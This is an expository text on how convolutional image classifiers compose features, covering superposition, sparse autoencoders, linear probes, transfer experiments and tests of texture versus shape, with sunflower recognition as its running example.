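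The evidence for the simpler features is stronger. Olah and colleagues found curve units in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet. In all four networks, they also found a second family of units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These units seem to help find the outlines of objects against a blurred background, as in many flower photographs. Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but VGG-16 is so similar to VGG-19 that it very likely has units like L and R.

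### One unit, several features

The weights from the car unit in mixed4c spread the car feature over several units in the next layer that mainly respond to dogs, instead of forming a better car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units. It produces polysemantic units, such as one in mixed4e that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

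A small example shows how a later layer could still tell the features apart. Two units, u1 and u2, respond as follows:

| Picture | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 3 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 0 | 3 |
| Car | 3 | 3 |

A unit in the next layer that computes ReLU(u1 + u2 − 3) gives 3 for the car and 0 for either dog. It fails only if dogs facing both ways appear at the same place, which rarely happens. Neither u1 nor u2 is a car detector, and an overlap score would probably label both "dog".

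Tracing weights becomes much harder under these conditions. A large weight from u1 could carry information about dogs or about cars.

### Separating mixed features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from the mixed units. Let x be the list of all unit values at one position of a layer. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f(1) · d(1) + f(2) · d(2) + …

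where b is a fixed list, each d is a direction across the units, and each f is a number, zero or greater, that states how strongly that feature is present. There are more directions than units. Training adjusts the directions to keep two things small, the error of the approximation and the sum of the f values, with a constant λ that sets how much the second one counts.

In the example above, an autoencoder with only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) must represent the car as 3 of each, which sums to 6. With a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), it can represent the car as 4.24 of that direction alone. Because the sum is lower and the approximation is just as good, training favours a separate feature for cars.

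The same bias can mislead anyone studying how features combine. Petals and disc texture could replace the two dogs in the example, and a flower head, where both occur together, could replace the car. The autoencoder would again learn a third direction and would seem to have found a flower-head feature. But the layer may only respond to petals and discs separately, and the autoencoder may have combined them. To show that the network combines them, one would have to find a later unit that uses both together.

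#### The missing curve detectors

Earlier researchers had found curve units in InceptionV1, but these left gaps between orientations. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. When tested on drawn curves, some of the autoencoders' features matched known units and others filled the gaps. InceptionV1 therefore represents curves for which it has no dedicated unit.

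Other units also split into simpler features. A unit for boundaries with fur on one side became a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. A unit in mixed3b that responded to curves in two very different orientations became three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had produced the third by mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened, as one would expect if the two orientations rarely occur at the same place.

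Gorton checked photographs from ten levels of activation, from the weakest to the strongest, which guards against errors from looking only at a unit's top nine pictures. The paper gives examples but does not try to show how common such features are. It also reports no ablation, so there is no direct evidence that later layers use the new curve features.

Another complication is specific to InceptionV1, which has layers split into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. In these layers, Gorton trained each autoencoder on a single branch, assuming that a feature would stay within it. Later experiments showed that many features spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the five-by-five branch of mixed3b had only about 80% of its positive weight there. VGG-16 has no branches, so it is simpler to use for this kind of work.

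#### Linking features instead of units

Features that spread over many units can still have links between layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses the definition of a circuit from *Zoom In*, in which the link between two directions is

link = Σ e(k) · w(k, c) · d(c)

where d is the direction in the lower layer, e the direction in the upper layer, and w(k, c) the weight from lower unit c to upper unit k at one position of the window. For a single unit in each layer, the formula reduces to one ordinary weight.

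Let the lower feature's direction d be (0.6, 0.8) and the upper feature's direction e be (0.8, 0.6). The first upper unit has weights 2 and 0 from the two lower units, and the second has weights −1 and 3. A value of 1 for the lower feature adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the first upper unit and −0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8 to the second. The link between the features is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 2.04. If other inputs hold the second upper unit below zero on a given photograph, that unit is inactive and the effect on the upper feature is only 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. A link calculated from the weights is therefore a first estimate of the effect on a real photograph.

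An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes one layer's activations but does not explain how those activations arose, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) points out. The paper uses crosscoders, which decompose the activations of many layers at once. A crosscoder can track a petal feature that several layers share, but finding how features interact still requires a separate analysis.

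### Good scores on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a version of Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia language models, which are not convolutional, and trained autoencoders on each original network and on copies with random weights. Another language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge whether highlighted words in other passages had activated that feature.

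The random copies often scored about as well as the trained network, especially among the larger models. On Pythia-6.9b, the largest, the results overlapped. A control that replaced every word's representation with random noise scored close to chance, so the test detects a complete lack of structure, but it doesn't distinguish structure the network learned from structure already in the text.

Heap and colleagues also calculated how widely each feature's activation spread over different words, and this measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random copies. The spread grew with depth in the trained networks, which is consistent with features becoming more abstract, while most features in the random copies responded to only one or a few words, even in deep layers.

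The same figures may not hold for photographs, but the risk is similar. Yellow patches and long edges are distinct patterns that recur in pictures before any network processes them, and Nie and colleagues calculated how much of a picture random convolutional filters preserve. So an autoencoder trained on a random VGG-16 might well produce a feature that responds to yellow petals. A petal feature from the trained network would be more convincing if it also responded to white and pink petals and the random network's features did not.

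### Measuring links between concepts

Reading InceptionV1's weights took its researchers thousands of hours. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, automated a similar task for concepts that spread over many units. Their method needs photographs of one category, but no labels for the parts in them. It has three steps:

1. Divide each photograph into regions with similar activations. Start at the highest layer under study, then divide each region further using the layer below.
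2. Blank out everything around each region, run the region through the network again, and group regions from all the photographs by their average activations. The centre of each group is a concept.
3. For each earlier concept and each later one, measure whether a small change toward the earlier concept brings the later layer closer to the later concept.

For the third step, a linear classifier learns to separate regions of the earlier concept from random pictures, which gives a direction v in the earlier layer. Let x be that layer's activations for a region that belongs to the later concept, f the part of the network between the two layers, and q the centre of the later concept. With the sign set so that a positive value means "closer", the sensitivity is

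S(x) = −∇|f(x) − q| · v

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to x. The strength of the link is the share of regions for which S is positive. If a later concept has 60 regions and S is positive for 45 of them, the link is 0.75. This number measures how consistent the effect is and not how large, so an earlier concept that moves every region by a tiny amount gets the maximum of 1. Kowal and colleagues also repeated the calculation with different sets of random pictures and dropped links that were not statistically significant.

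They show one complete result for VGG-16, for the category "tow truck". In the eighth layer, a concept for wheels and another for patches of asphalt both link to a ninth-layer concept of a wheel on a road. In lower layers, stripes and the colour brown lead to a concept of green and brown stripes. At the last convolutional layer, one concept covers the trucks and another their surroundings, including the road, trees and people, and both strongly affect the label.

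#### What the validation covers

The regions grew with the receptive field from layer to layer, while those from an older method that divides photographs by colour stayed the same size. Kowal and colleagues expected this because they built their regions from each layer's activations.

In their causal test of the concepts, the researchers chose one concept in each of four layers for each of 50 randomly selected ImageNet categories. They subtracted each concept's direction from the activations while the network processed a picture. In every network they tested, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, so the networks depend on these concepts to identify the category.

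Evidence for the links is more indirect. For each concept, Kowal and colleagues averaged the link strengths along all the paths from it to the category. They compared this average with the category's score when the network processed only the concept's regions. The two rose together in VGG-16 and in a vision transformer. But a concept near the top could score well on both measures just because it shows most of the truck. The paper does not report a direct test, such as removing the wheel concept from the eighth layer and measuring how much the wheel-on-a-road concept weakens in the ninth.

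The number of concepts, averaged over ten categories, peaked at around 20 roughly 30% to 40% of the way through the network, then fell to about two in the last layers, typically an object and its background. The middle layers therefore seem the most promising place to find separate concepts for a sunflower's petals, disc and leaves.

The first two steps don't require a sunflower label, so one could run the method on daisies and sunflowers, leave out the final links to a category, and compare the petals in the two results. Petals may form a group just because they look alike, so one should also run the same steps on a VGG-16 with random weights. Analyzing four layers took about 15 minutes per category on one graphics processor, and analyzing every layer took 36 hours.

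### Features with more than one dimension

Sparse autoencoders represent each feature as a single direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that many features need several directions. A curve, for example, can have any orientation, so a sparse autoencoder has to divide the orientations into slices and use a separate feature for each. Their block-sparse featurizers group directions into blocks and limit how many blocks are active at once, but let the values within an active block vary freely. The size of a block's activation shows how strongly its feature is present, and the activation's direction within the block shows which version of the feature it is.

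They first tested this on artificial data made by adding together circles, spheres and other known shapes. Their three versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In InceptionV1, a single block of 16 dimensions then covered the entire family of curve features that Gorton's autoencoder had divided up. (The "petals" in this paper are the shapes that narrowly tuned units make on a circular plot and have nothing to do with flowers.)

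As a drawn curve turns through an angle θ, the block's activation traces a closed loop. Apart from a constant, any such loop is a sum of harmonics,

m(θ) = Σ [ a(n) · cos(nθ) + b(n) · sin(nθ) ], for n = 1, 2, 3, …

where a(n) and b(n) are lists with one number for each unit. A half turn adds 180° to θ. This reverses the sign of the first harmonic but leaves the second unchanged, since 2 × 180° is a full circle. The first harmonic therefore distinguishes an opening bracket from a closing one, and the second does not. In the curve block, the first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. Earlier researchers had noticed some curve units that respond equally to a curve and to the same curve after a half turn, and Fel and colleagues explain these as units that read the second harmonic.

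This changes how to count links. The eight petal units in the invented example might all represent a single feature whose orientation varies continuously. If so, an ablation should remove all eight together.

Fel and colleagues varied the drawn curves in their InceptionV1 study but did not intervene in the network. They also studied DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, and found that its features used two to four dimensions on average, even when each block had 16 available. In one block, synthesized pictures changed smoothly from leafy cabbages to cauliflower florets. A flower-head block might similarly range from daisies to sunflowers.

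The interventions in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, were on SDXL, a program that generates images from text. Moving the activations step by step through one block produced pretzels with different twists and knots, so positions within a block can control what a generator draws. The result does not show how a network that classifies photographs builds one feature from another.

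### Blurring a part and suppressing its feature

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared two interventions on the same features. The network was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional design, trained first on ImageNet and then on photographs of 70 aircraft families, which it named correctly 92.2% of the time. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the 768 units of the last convolutional stage. Sharma then tested eight of these features, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, using the 50 image patches that activated each feature most.

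| Intervention | Fall in the score of the correct label | Share of labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature everywhere in the picture | 0.098 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The network clearly depended on the regions that the features marked, but very little on any single feature. Sharma attributes this to the evidence for a label being spread over many features and places, which would be another reason to switch off petal features as a group. The comparison is also uneven, because blurring the landing gear removes everything the network could detect there, including edges, wheels and the shape of the fuselage behind, while suppressing a feature removes only one part of the network's description of the image. Sharma picked the eight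 features by hand, and most also responded to something besides their main subject.

A feature can also be strongly active without affecting the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) therefore applies sparse autoencoders to hidden units' contributions to the output rather than to their activations. It reports that in image classifiers these contributions become sparser from layer to layer, and that units' positive and negative effects on the output become less correlated. It also uses the resulting groups of units to change the network's output, which tests whether they causally influence a label. For a sunflower, the method could show whether petal features raise the score for "daisy", but it would not show features that the network computes but does not use for its output.

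### Exchanging two weights

Switching off an edge unit affects every later unit that uses it. A more precise test changes only the weights between the edge unit and the petal unit. According to *Zoom In*, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of an edit like this. In the invented petal unit, setting the weight from R to zero should remove the response to every petal, since L alone does not overcome the bias.

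Swapping the two inputs gives a more distinctive prediction. If p took R from the left of its window and L from the right, it should stop responding to petals and start responding to the gaps between neighbouring petals, where a closing bracket stands to the left of an opening one. A unit that added up curved edges regardless of position would not change. None of the studies above reports making this edit for a petal. Researchers could try it in VGG-16 on any unit whose largest weights take L from the left and R from the right, testing the unit first with daisies and then with sunflowers. If the swap reduced the response to both flowers by a similar proportion, both would be exciting the unit through the same arrangement of edges.

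It is hard to decide which of the thousands of weights to exchange. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes how to cut a network back to a smaller circuit that preserves a chosen feature, which could narrow the choice. Someone could prune VGG-16 to little more than what a petal unit needs to respond to daisies, then run sunflower photographs through the remaining circuit. If the unit still responded about as strongly as it did before pruning, the features that detect daisy petals would be enough to explain its response to the sunflower.

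## Recognizing new flowers from frozen features

Sunflower is not one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, so a network trained on that dataset can only divide its probability among wrong names when it is shown a photo of one. In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, Warden (2018) points out that these networks are trained as if every picture shows one of the known objects, so they cannot output "I don't know". When he worked at the company Jetpac, people who tried AlexNet on a demonstration phone kept pointing it at their own faces, and he found it hard to convince them that the network was a breakthrough.

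The wrong name can also come with a high probability. With s for the scores, softmax computes

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

where the sum runs over all 1,000 categories. If "daisy" scores 10 and the other 999 categories score 0, the probability of "daisy" is 22,026 / 23,025, or about 96%. Subtracting 8 from every score leaves that figure unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. A confident "daisy" therefore shows that the other names fitted worse, and the photograph may still have looked little like a daisy to the network.

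Published outputs for sunflowers are hard to find. A tutorial by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, runs a small convolutional network called MobileNetV2, trained on ImageNet, on 2,936 photographs of daisies, dandelions, roses, sunflowers and tulips. The six names it prints are daisy (three times), coral fungus, rapeseed and birdhouse. The list doesn't match names to photographs, so we can't tell which name the network gave any particular sunflower.

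Two image collections suggest ways to study the question on a larger scale. ImageNet-O, which *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) uses in work on plant diseases, contains 2,000 pictures from categories outside ImageNet-1k. Its makers chose pictures that ImageNet networks misname with high confidence, so it cannot show how common such errors are. *MOS* (2021) uses 10,000 photographs drawn at random from 110 plant categories that ImageNet-1k lacks. A sample like that would better show how confident a network usually is about a plant it has no name for.

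### Training only the last layer

To find out whether the network has features that would help it recognize a sunflower, researchers freeze the trained network, which means that they stop its weights from changing, and train a simple new classifier on the activations of one layer. This classifier is called a linear probe. With z for the list of activations, it computes

s = w(1) · z(1) + w(2) · z(2) + … + w(n) · z(n) + b

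p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

where p is the probability that the picture shows a sunflower. Training adjusts only the weights w and the bias b. To distinguish several categories, the probe computes one such sum for each and applies softmax.

Suppose a layer has three features, for yellow surfaces, grainy discs and wheels. A sunflower gives the values 3, 2 and 0, and a yellow taxi gives 3, 0 and 2. A probe with weights 1, 2 and −2 and a bias of −4 gives the sunflower a score of 3 + 4 − 0 − 4 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. The taxi's score is 3 + 0 − 4 − 4 = −5, which corresponds to a probability of less than 1%.

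Because the layers underneath stay frozen, the probe can only weight and add features the network already computes. It can't create a feature for discs if the network lacks one. The probe needs labelled sunflowers to find its weights, so its success shows that the network already had usable features, but not that the original network ever combined them in that way.

The TensorFlow tutorial then trains a probe on the same five flowers. MobileNetV2 reduces each photograph to 1,280 numbers. The probe has 6,405 weights and biases, while the 2.3 million weights below it stay fixed. After ten passes through the training photographs, it named 90% of 734 other photographs correctly. That figure includes daisies, which were already an ImageNet category, and the tutorial doesn't give a separate one for sunflowers.

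The probe has to be tested on photographs that weren't used to fit it, because its accuracy on the training photographs means very little. With 4,096 inputs, it has far more weights than examples, so it can almost always separate 60 photographs perfectly, even with shuffled labels.

Many early studies used a linear support vector machine, or SVM, as the probe. It also computes a weighted sum of the activations but chooses the weights differently. The version in Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, minimizes

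½ |w|² + C · Σ max(1 − y · (w · z), 0)

where the sum runs over the training photographs, and y is 1 for a sunflower and −1 for anything else. A sunflower with a weighted sum of 2 adds nothing to the penalty, one with 0.4 adds 0.6, and a tulip with 0.4 adds 1.4. The first term keeps the weights small, which limits how closely the SVM can fit the peculiarities of a few photographs, and C sets the balance between the two.

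### Caltech-101 from ImageNet features

Zeiler and Fergus tested frozen features on Caltech-101, a collection of 9,144 photographs of objects. They kept the first seven layers of their ImageNet network fixed and trained a new softmax layer on top. For comparison, they trained the whole network from scratch on the same photographs.

| Training photographs per category | Frozen ImageNet features | Trained from scratch |
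|---|---|---|
| 15 | 83.8% | 22.8% |
| 30 | 86.5% | 46.5% |

The best earlier result with 30 photographs per category was 84.3%. On Caltech-256, a larger collection, the frozen features needed six training photographs per category to beat the best earlier method, which used 60.

Training from scratch gives low scores because thirty photographs per category, about 3,000 in all, are far too few for a network with millions of weights. The gap between the two columns confirms that the pretrained network learned something useful from ImageNet, but it doesn't show what. The figures are also averages over every category, so they don't show how well the network recognizes sunflowers, even if the collection includes them.

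In any such test, a network might do well on a photograph just because it had trained on it, and some Caltech photographs were also in ImageNet. Zeiler and Fergus looked for these duplicates using normalized correlation, which measures how closely two pictures match pixel by pixel, whatever their overall brightness and contrast. They found 44 shared pictures for Caltech-101, with at most 10 in any one category. They removed these from the ImageNet training set and trained the network again. This method would remove identical photographs, but not a different photograph of the same object or a goldfinch picture with a sunflower in the background.

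They also fitted a separate SVM to each of several layers, using 30 training photographs per category for Caltech-101 and 60 for Caltech-256:

| Layer | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that features become more powerful with depth. The table supports this up to layer 5, after which results on Caltech-101 stop improving. If an SVM does better on layer 5 than on layer 1, the layers in between must have computed something that a weighted sum of layer 1's features couldn't supply. We would expect this if the network builds complex features from simple ones.

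Part of the gain may come from pooling rather than from more complex features. In an early layer, each value belongs to an exact place in the picture, so shifting the flower a few pixels to the left changes which SVM weights apply to it. Pooling makes later layers more tolerant of such shifts. Averaging each feature map over all its positions before fitting the SVM would make the comparison between layers fairer.

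### Transfer from one half of ImageNet to the other

In an experiment of a different design, accuracy fell as researchers transferred more layers. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, worked with an eight-layer network like AlexNet, and took these steps:

1. Divide ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, with 500 categories and about 645,000 photographs each.
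2. Train one network on A and another on B.
3. Copy the first n layers of the A network into a new network and freeze them. Give the remaining layers random weights and train those on B.
4. As a control, do the same with the first n layers of the B network.

A network trained on B in the ordinary way reached 62.5% accuracy. The new networks did almost as well with their first one or two layers copied from A. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven.

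This is consistent with Zeiler and Fergus's table. They put a single classifier directly on each layer, so a classifier on a deeper layer received features that more of the network had processed. The networks in this experiment always had eight layers, so each frozen layer left one fewer to train on B. Good transfer from layer 2 only means that six newly trained layers can learn to recognize new categories from edges, colours and their simple combinations.

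In the control, Yosinski and colleagues froze the first four or five layers of the B network and retrained the others on B itself. Accuracy fell even though the task was the same. They concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and that the new upper layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones. This effect caused most of the loss when three to five layers were frozen. Features that had become specialized for the categories in A caused most of the loss only at layers 6 and 7.

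The loss in the control is also weak evidence of composition. If the upper layers relied only on general edges and textures, retraining them should have been easy. The result suggests that they depend on particular features in the layers below, but it doesn't identify which ones.

With seven layers frozen, only the output layer is new, so the experiment is a linear probe. Accuracy with features from A was about 8 percentage points lower than with ordinary training on B. Yosinski and colleagues then divided ImageNet into 551 man-made and 449 natural categories, and the gap grew to about 25 points.

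A sunflower would probably fall between these two cases. ImageNet has 13 categories of cats, and a random division leaves six or seven in each half, so the A network learns about some cats before its features are transferred to others. ImageNet also includes the daisy, a close relative of the sunflower, but few other flowers. Even transfer between man-made and natural things worked better than random weights, which gave near-chance accuracy when three or more random layers were frozen. Yosinski and colleagues add that training with three random layers failed to converge and that other settings might do better.

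They also let the copied layers continue to learn from B, which is called fine-tuning. The loss in accuracy disappeared, and accuracy rose to an average of 1.6 points above ordinary training. Fine-tuning makes better classifiers, but it can also create the features that a test on sunflowers is supposed to find, so only results from frozen layers show what the network had already learned.

### A hundred and two kinds of flower

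Flowers are a harder test than general objects because different kinds share most of their parts. Oxford 102 Flowers contains 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower, including sunflowers, with 40 to 258 photographs of each.

Razavian and colleagues tried it with OverFeat, a network similar to AlexNet that had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They used the 4,096 values from its first fully connected layer to train one SVM for every pair of flowers, 5,151 in all. Of these, 101 compare sunflowers with another flower. For each new photograph, every SVM votes for one flower of its pair. In a second version, they added cropped and rotated copies of the training photographs and rescaled the activations.

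In *Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification*, Murabito, Spampinato and colleagues (2017) trained VGG-19 and Inception on ImageNet without its 120 dog breeds, then fine-tuned both on about 8,000 photographs of dogs. They used the resulting networks as feature extractors for Oxford Flowers, with a new softmax classifier on top.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports the highest score in this group, from linear probes on the frozen features of a vision transformer with 7 billion weights.

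| Features | What the network learned from | Accuracy on Oxford Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | No network | 43.0% |
| Edge patterns inside the flower | No network | 55.1% |
| Colour and three edge measures combined | No network | 72.8% |
| OverFeat | ImageNet-1k | 74.7% |
| OverFeat, second version | ImageNet-1k | 86.8% |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet without dogs, then dogs | 59.2% |
| Inception | ImageNet without dogs, then dogs | 77.8% |
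| DINOv3 | Photographs without labels | 99.7% |

Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The features therefore transfer well to flowers, most of which have no ImageNet category.

Murabito and colleagues attribute their results to features that aren't specific to dogs and capture fine details useful for many subjects. But both networks had also learned 880 other ImageNet categories before fine-tuning, and some of the features that helped with flowers may remain from that training. VGG-19's much lower score is hard to interpret because the networks differ in many ways.

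DINOv3 misclassified only three photographs in a thousand, but its result is the least informative about composition in convolutional networks. It is a transformer, and the training images for a model of this size almost certainly include sunflowers, with or without labels. The same paper reports 99.7% for AM-RADIOv2.5, another transformer. That network was trained to imitate other large networks, so it could also have learned to recognize sunflowers from them. For these models, the sunflower is a held-out category only in the weakest sense, if at all. ImageNet-1k probably contains far fewer sunflowers.

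### Colour and texture without petals

None of these scores requires a petal feature. The invented probe earlier in this section identified a sunflower from its yellow surface and grainy disc, giving no weight to petals.

The Oxford results make this a serious objection. A classifier using colour alone named 43% of the photographs correctly. Combining colour with three hand-designed measures of edges gave 72.8%, two points below the 74.7% reached by the first version of OverFeat, and none of the four measures was designed to detect petals. The hand-designed measures had the advantage of being applied to flowers already cut out of their backgrounds, while OverFeat processed the whole photograph. Still, a network could reach 74.7% mostly through colour and texture, and this is more likely because ImageNet networks are known to rely more on texture than on shape.

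The features a probe needs also depend on the other categories. Yellow would be enough to tell sunflowers from red roses. But TensorFlow's set of five flowers includes dandelions, which are also yellow, so a probe there must use something more, which could be the dark disc or the size of the flower.

A probe for petals would be a more direct test than a probe for sunflowers. At conv4_3 in VGG-16, the feature maps have 28 by 28 positions, and a petal of the 180-pixel sunflower covers about six by two of them. Researchers could mark the petals by hand in photographs of daisies, roses and tulips, and train a probe to separate positions on petals from positions on leaves, discs, lemons and yellow taxis. They would then apply the probe unchanged to sunflowers. Because its 512 weights would be set without using any sunflowers, success would mean that a direction learned from other flowers' petals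 also fits the sunflower's. A VGG-16 with random weights would again serve as a control.

### Sunflowers and black-eyed Susans

Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, came closest to asking which parts of a sunflower a network uses. They taught a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to tell sunflowers from black-eyed Susans, which also have yellow petals around a dark centre. They trained only the new output layer for 30 passes through the photographs, then the whole network for another five.

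Their network therefore learned from labelled sunflowers, and its features could change during the last five training passes. The training set had 86 photographs of the two flowers. The network then classified all 29 validation photographs correctly, but a network with a true accuracy of about 90% could also get a perfect score on so few.

To see what the network relied on, Kirchler and colleagues edited pictures of flowers and watched how the classification score changed. They made the edits with StyleGAN2, an image generator they had trained on the flower photographs. StyleGAN2 builds a picture in several layers, and a user can take the settings for some layers from one flower and the rest from another, which can combine, for example, one flower's outline with another's colours.

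The exact shade of yellow made little difference to the score, while the centre mattered much more. Two of the edited flowers had almost identical petals, but the network labelled the one with the darker, slightly smaller centre a black-eyed Susan. Other edited pictures showed that the size of the centre alone did not determine the label. Kirchler and colleagues concluded that no simple rule, such as larger petals making one label more likely, describes how the network assigns labels.

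They ran the same kind of test on a second network, trained to tell oxeye daisies from Californian poppies. It relied mainly on colour, as the objection about colour would predict. But when they gave a flower white petals and a yellow centre while keeping its shape much closer to a poppy's, the network still classified it as a poppy with moderate confidence, so it had evidently learned more than colour.

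These are a few hand-picked pictures, and the generator often changes several things at once. In the pair with nearly identical petals, for example, the centre became both darker and smaller. Petals were also of little use in the first network's task. Sunflowers and black-eyed Susans both have them, so even an excellent petal feature would not help tell the two apart if it responded equally to both.

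A frozen probe would allow a stricter test of whether the network combines petals and centre. One could cut the disc out of each flower, paste it into the other's ring of petals, and compare the probe's scores for all four combinations. In this invented example, a higher score means "sunflower":

| | Sunflower disc | Black-eyed Susan disc |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower petals | 6 | 1 |
| Black-eyed Susan petals | 2 | −1 |

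If every feature responded either to the petals or to the disc, their effects would simply add up. Starting from −1, sunflower petals add 2 and a sunflower disc adds 3, so the complete sunflower should score 4. If it scores 6, the extra 2 points would have to come from features in the frozen network that depend on both parts, because the probe can only add. The two unmixed flowers should go through the same cutting and pasting, since the seams might also affect the score. Even then, a feature that only needed enough yellow and enough grain anywhere in the picture could produce the same extra points.

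## Testing whether the arrangement of parts matters

Suppose a network has one feature for petals and another for discs, and recognizes a flower by adding up their responses. It would give the same score to a sunflower and to a heap of loose petals with a disc beside it. This network detects the parts but not their arrangement, so it falls short of composition.

The obvious test is to rearrange the flower's parts and compare the network's scores for the intact and rearranged versions. If the scores are about equal, the arrangement made little difference. A much lower score for the rearranged version is harder to interpret, because cutting up a picture also breaks some edges and creates new ones. Researchers have run similar tests on pictures of animals and everyday objects, and they disagree about the results.

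### How pooling loses position

Many networks, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, average each of their final feature maps over all its positions. With N for the number of positions, the score for a category is then, apart from a constant,

s = Σ w(k) · [ (1/N) Σ h(k, x, y) ]

where the first sum runs over the units k and the second over the positions. Swapping values between positions changes none of the averages, so it can't change the score. If a petal unit has a value of 3 at eight of 49 positions and 0 elsewhere, its average is 24/49, or 0.49, whether the eight positions form a ring or a row.

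ResNet-50 could still use arrangement, because each value in its last feature maps can depend on the whole image. A unit in those maps could respond to a ring of petals before the averaging. Averaging discards only the positions of features that earlier layers haven't already combined.

VGG-16 loses information about position more gradually. Its pooling steps leave a 7 by 7 grid, and the first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position in it. VGG-16 could therefore use the rough layout of a picture even if none of its convolutional units did.

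### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use how parts of a picture are arranged at large scale. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which one-by-one filters replace many of the three-by-three ones, so each value in the last layer depends only on a small patch of the picture. The network computes 2,048 features for each patch, turns them into a score for every category, and averages the scores over all patches.

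BagNet's first five guesses included the correct label 87.6% of the time with patches 33 pixels wide, and 80.5% of the time with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet. On the 180-pixel sunflower from earlier examples, a 33-pixel patch can show both edges of a petal or the place where a petal meets the disc, but not the whole ring of petals.

The patches that contributed most to each category explain some of this success. BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Similarly, adding a pile of petals to a picture of a flower should give the network more evidence for "flower".

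So a network can do well on ImageNet without knowing how the parts of an object fit together. To find out whether ordinary networks work like this, Brendel and Bethge first scrambled pictures with a texture synthesis program. It creates a new picture that matches the original in the quantities

G(k, l) = Σ h(k, x, y) · h(l, x, y)

for every pair of units k and l. Because the sum runs over all positions, G records which features occur together but not where. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled pictures, many of which are hard for people to recognize. This probably overstates how little VGG-16 uses arrangement. The values of h come from a network's own hidden layers, and late units with wide receptive fields can preserve some of the layout.

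They also covered patches of a picture one at a time and then all together. If the network treats each place separately, the effect of covering all the patches should equal the sum of their separate effects, as with the exchanged petals and discs in the probe example. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks departed from it more. In a flower with eight petals and a 180-pixel head, the middles of neighbouring petals are about 50 pixels apart, so VGG-16 might treat even neighbouring petals as nearly independent evidence.

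### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. One image had a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 categories, starting only from pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. They recorded how often each network, and human volunteers, chose the shape's category and how often they chose the texture's.

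| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither category.

This preference depends on the training pictures. Geirhos and his co-authors repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface texture no longer helped to predict the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. That network chose the shape 81% of the time. BagNets learned the repainted set much less well than ResNet-50 did. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet and 10.0% on the repainted version, compared with 92.9% and 79.0% for ResNet-50. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use larger structures when small patches are no longer enough to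 predict the label.

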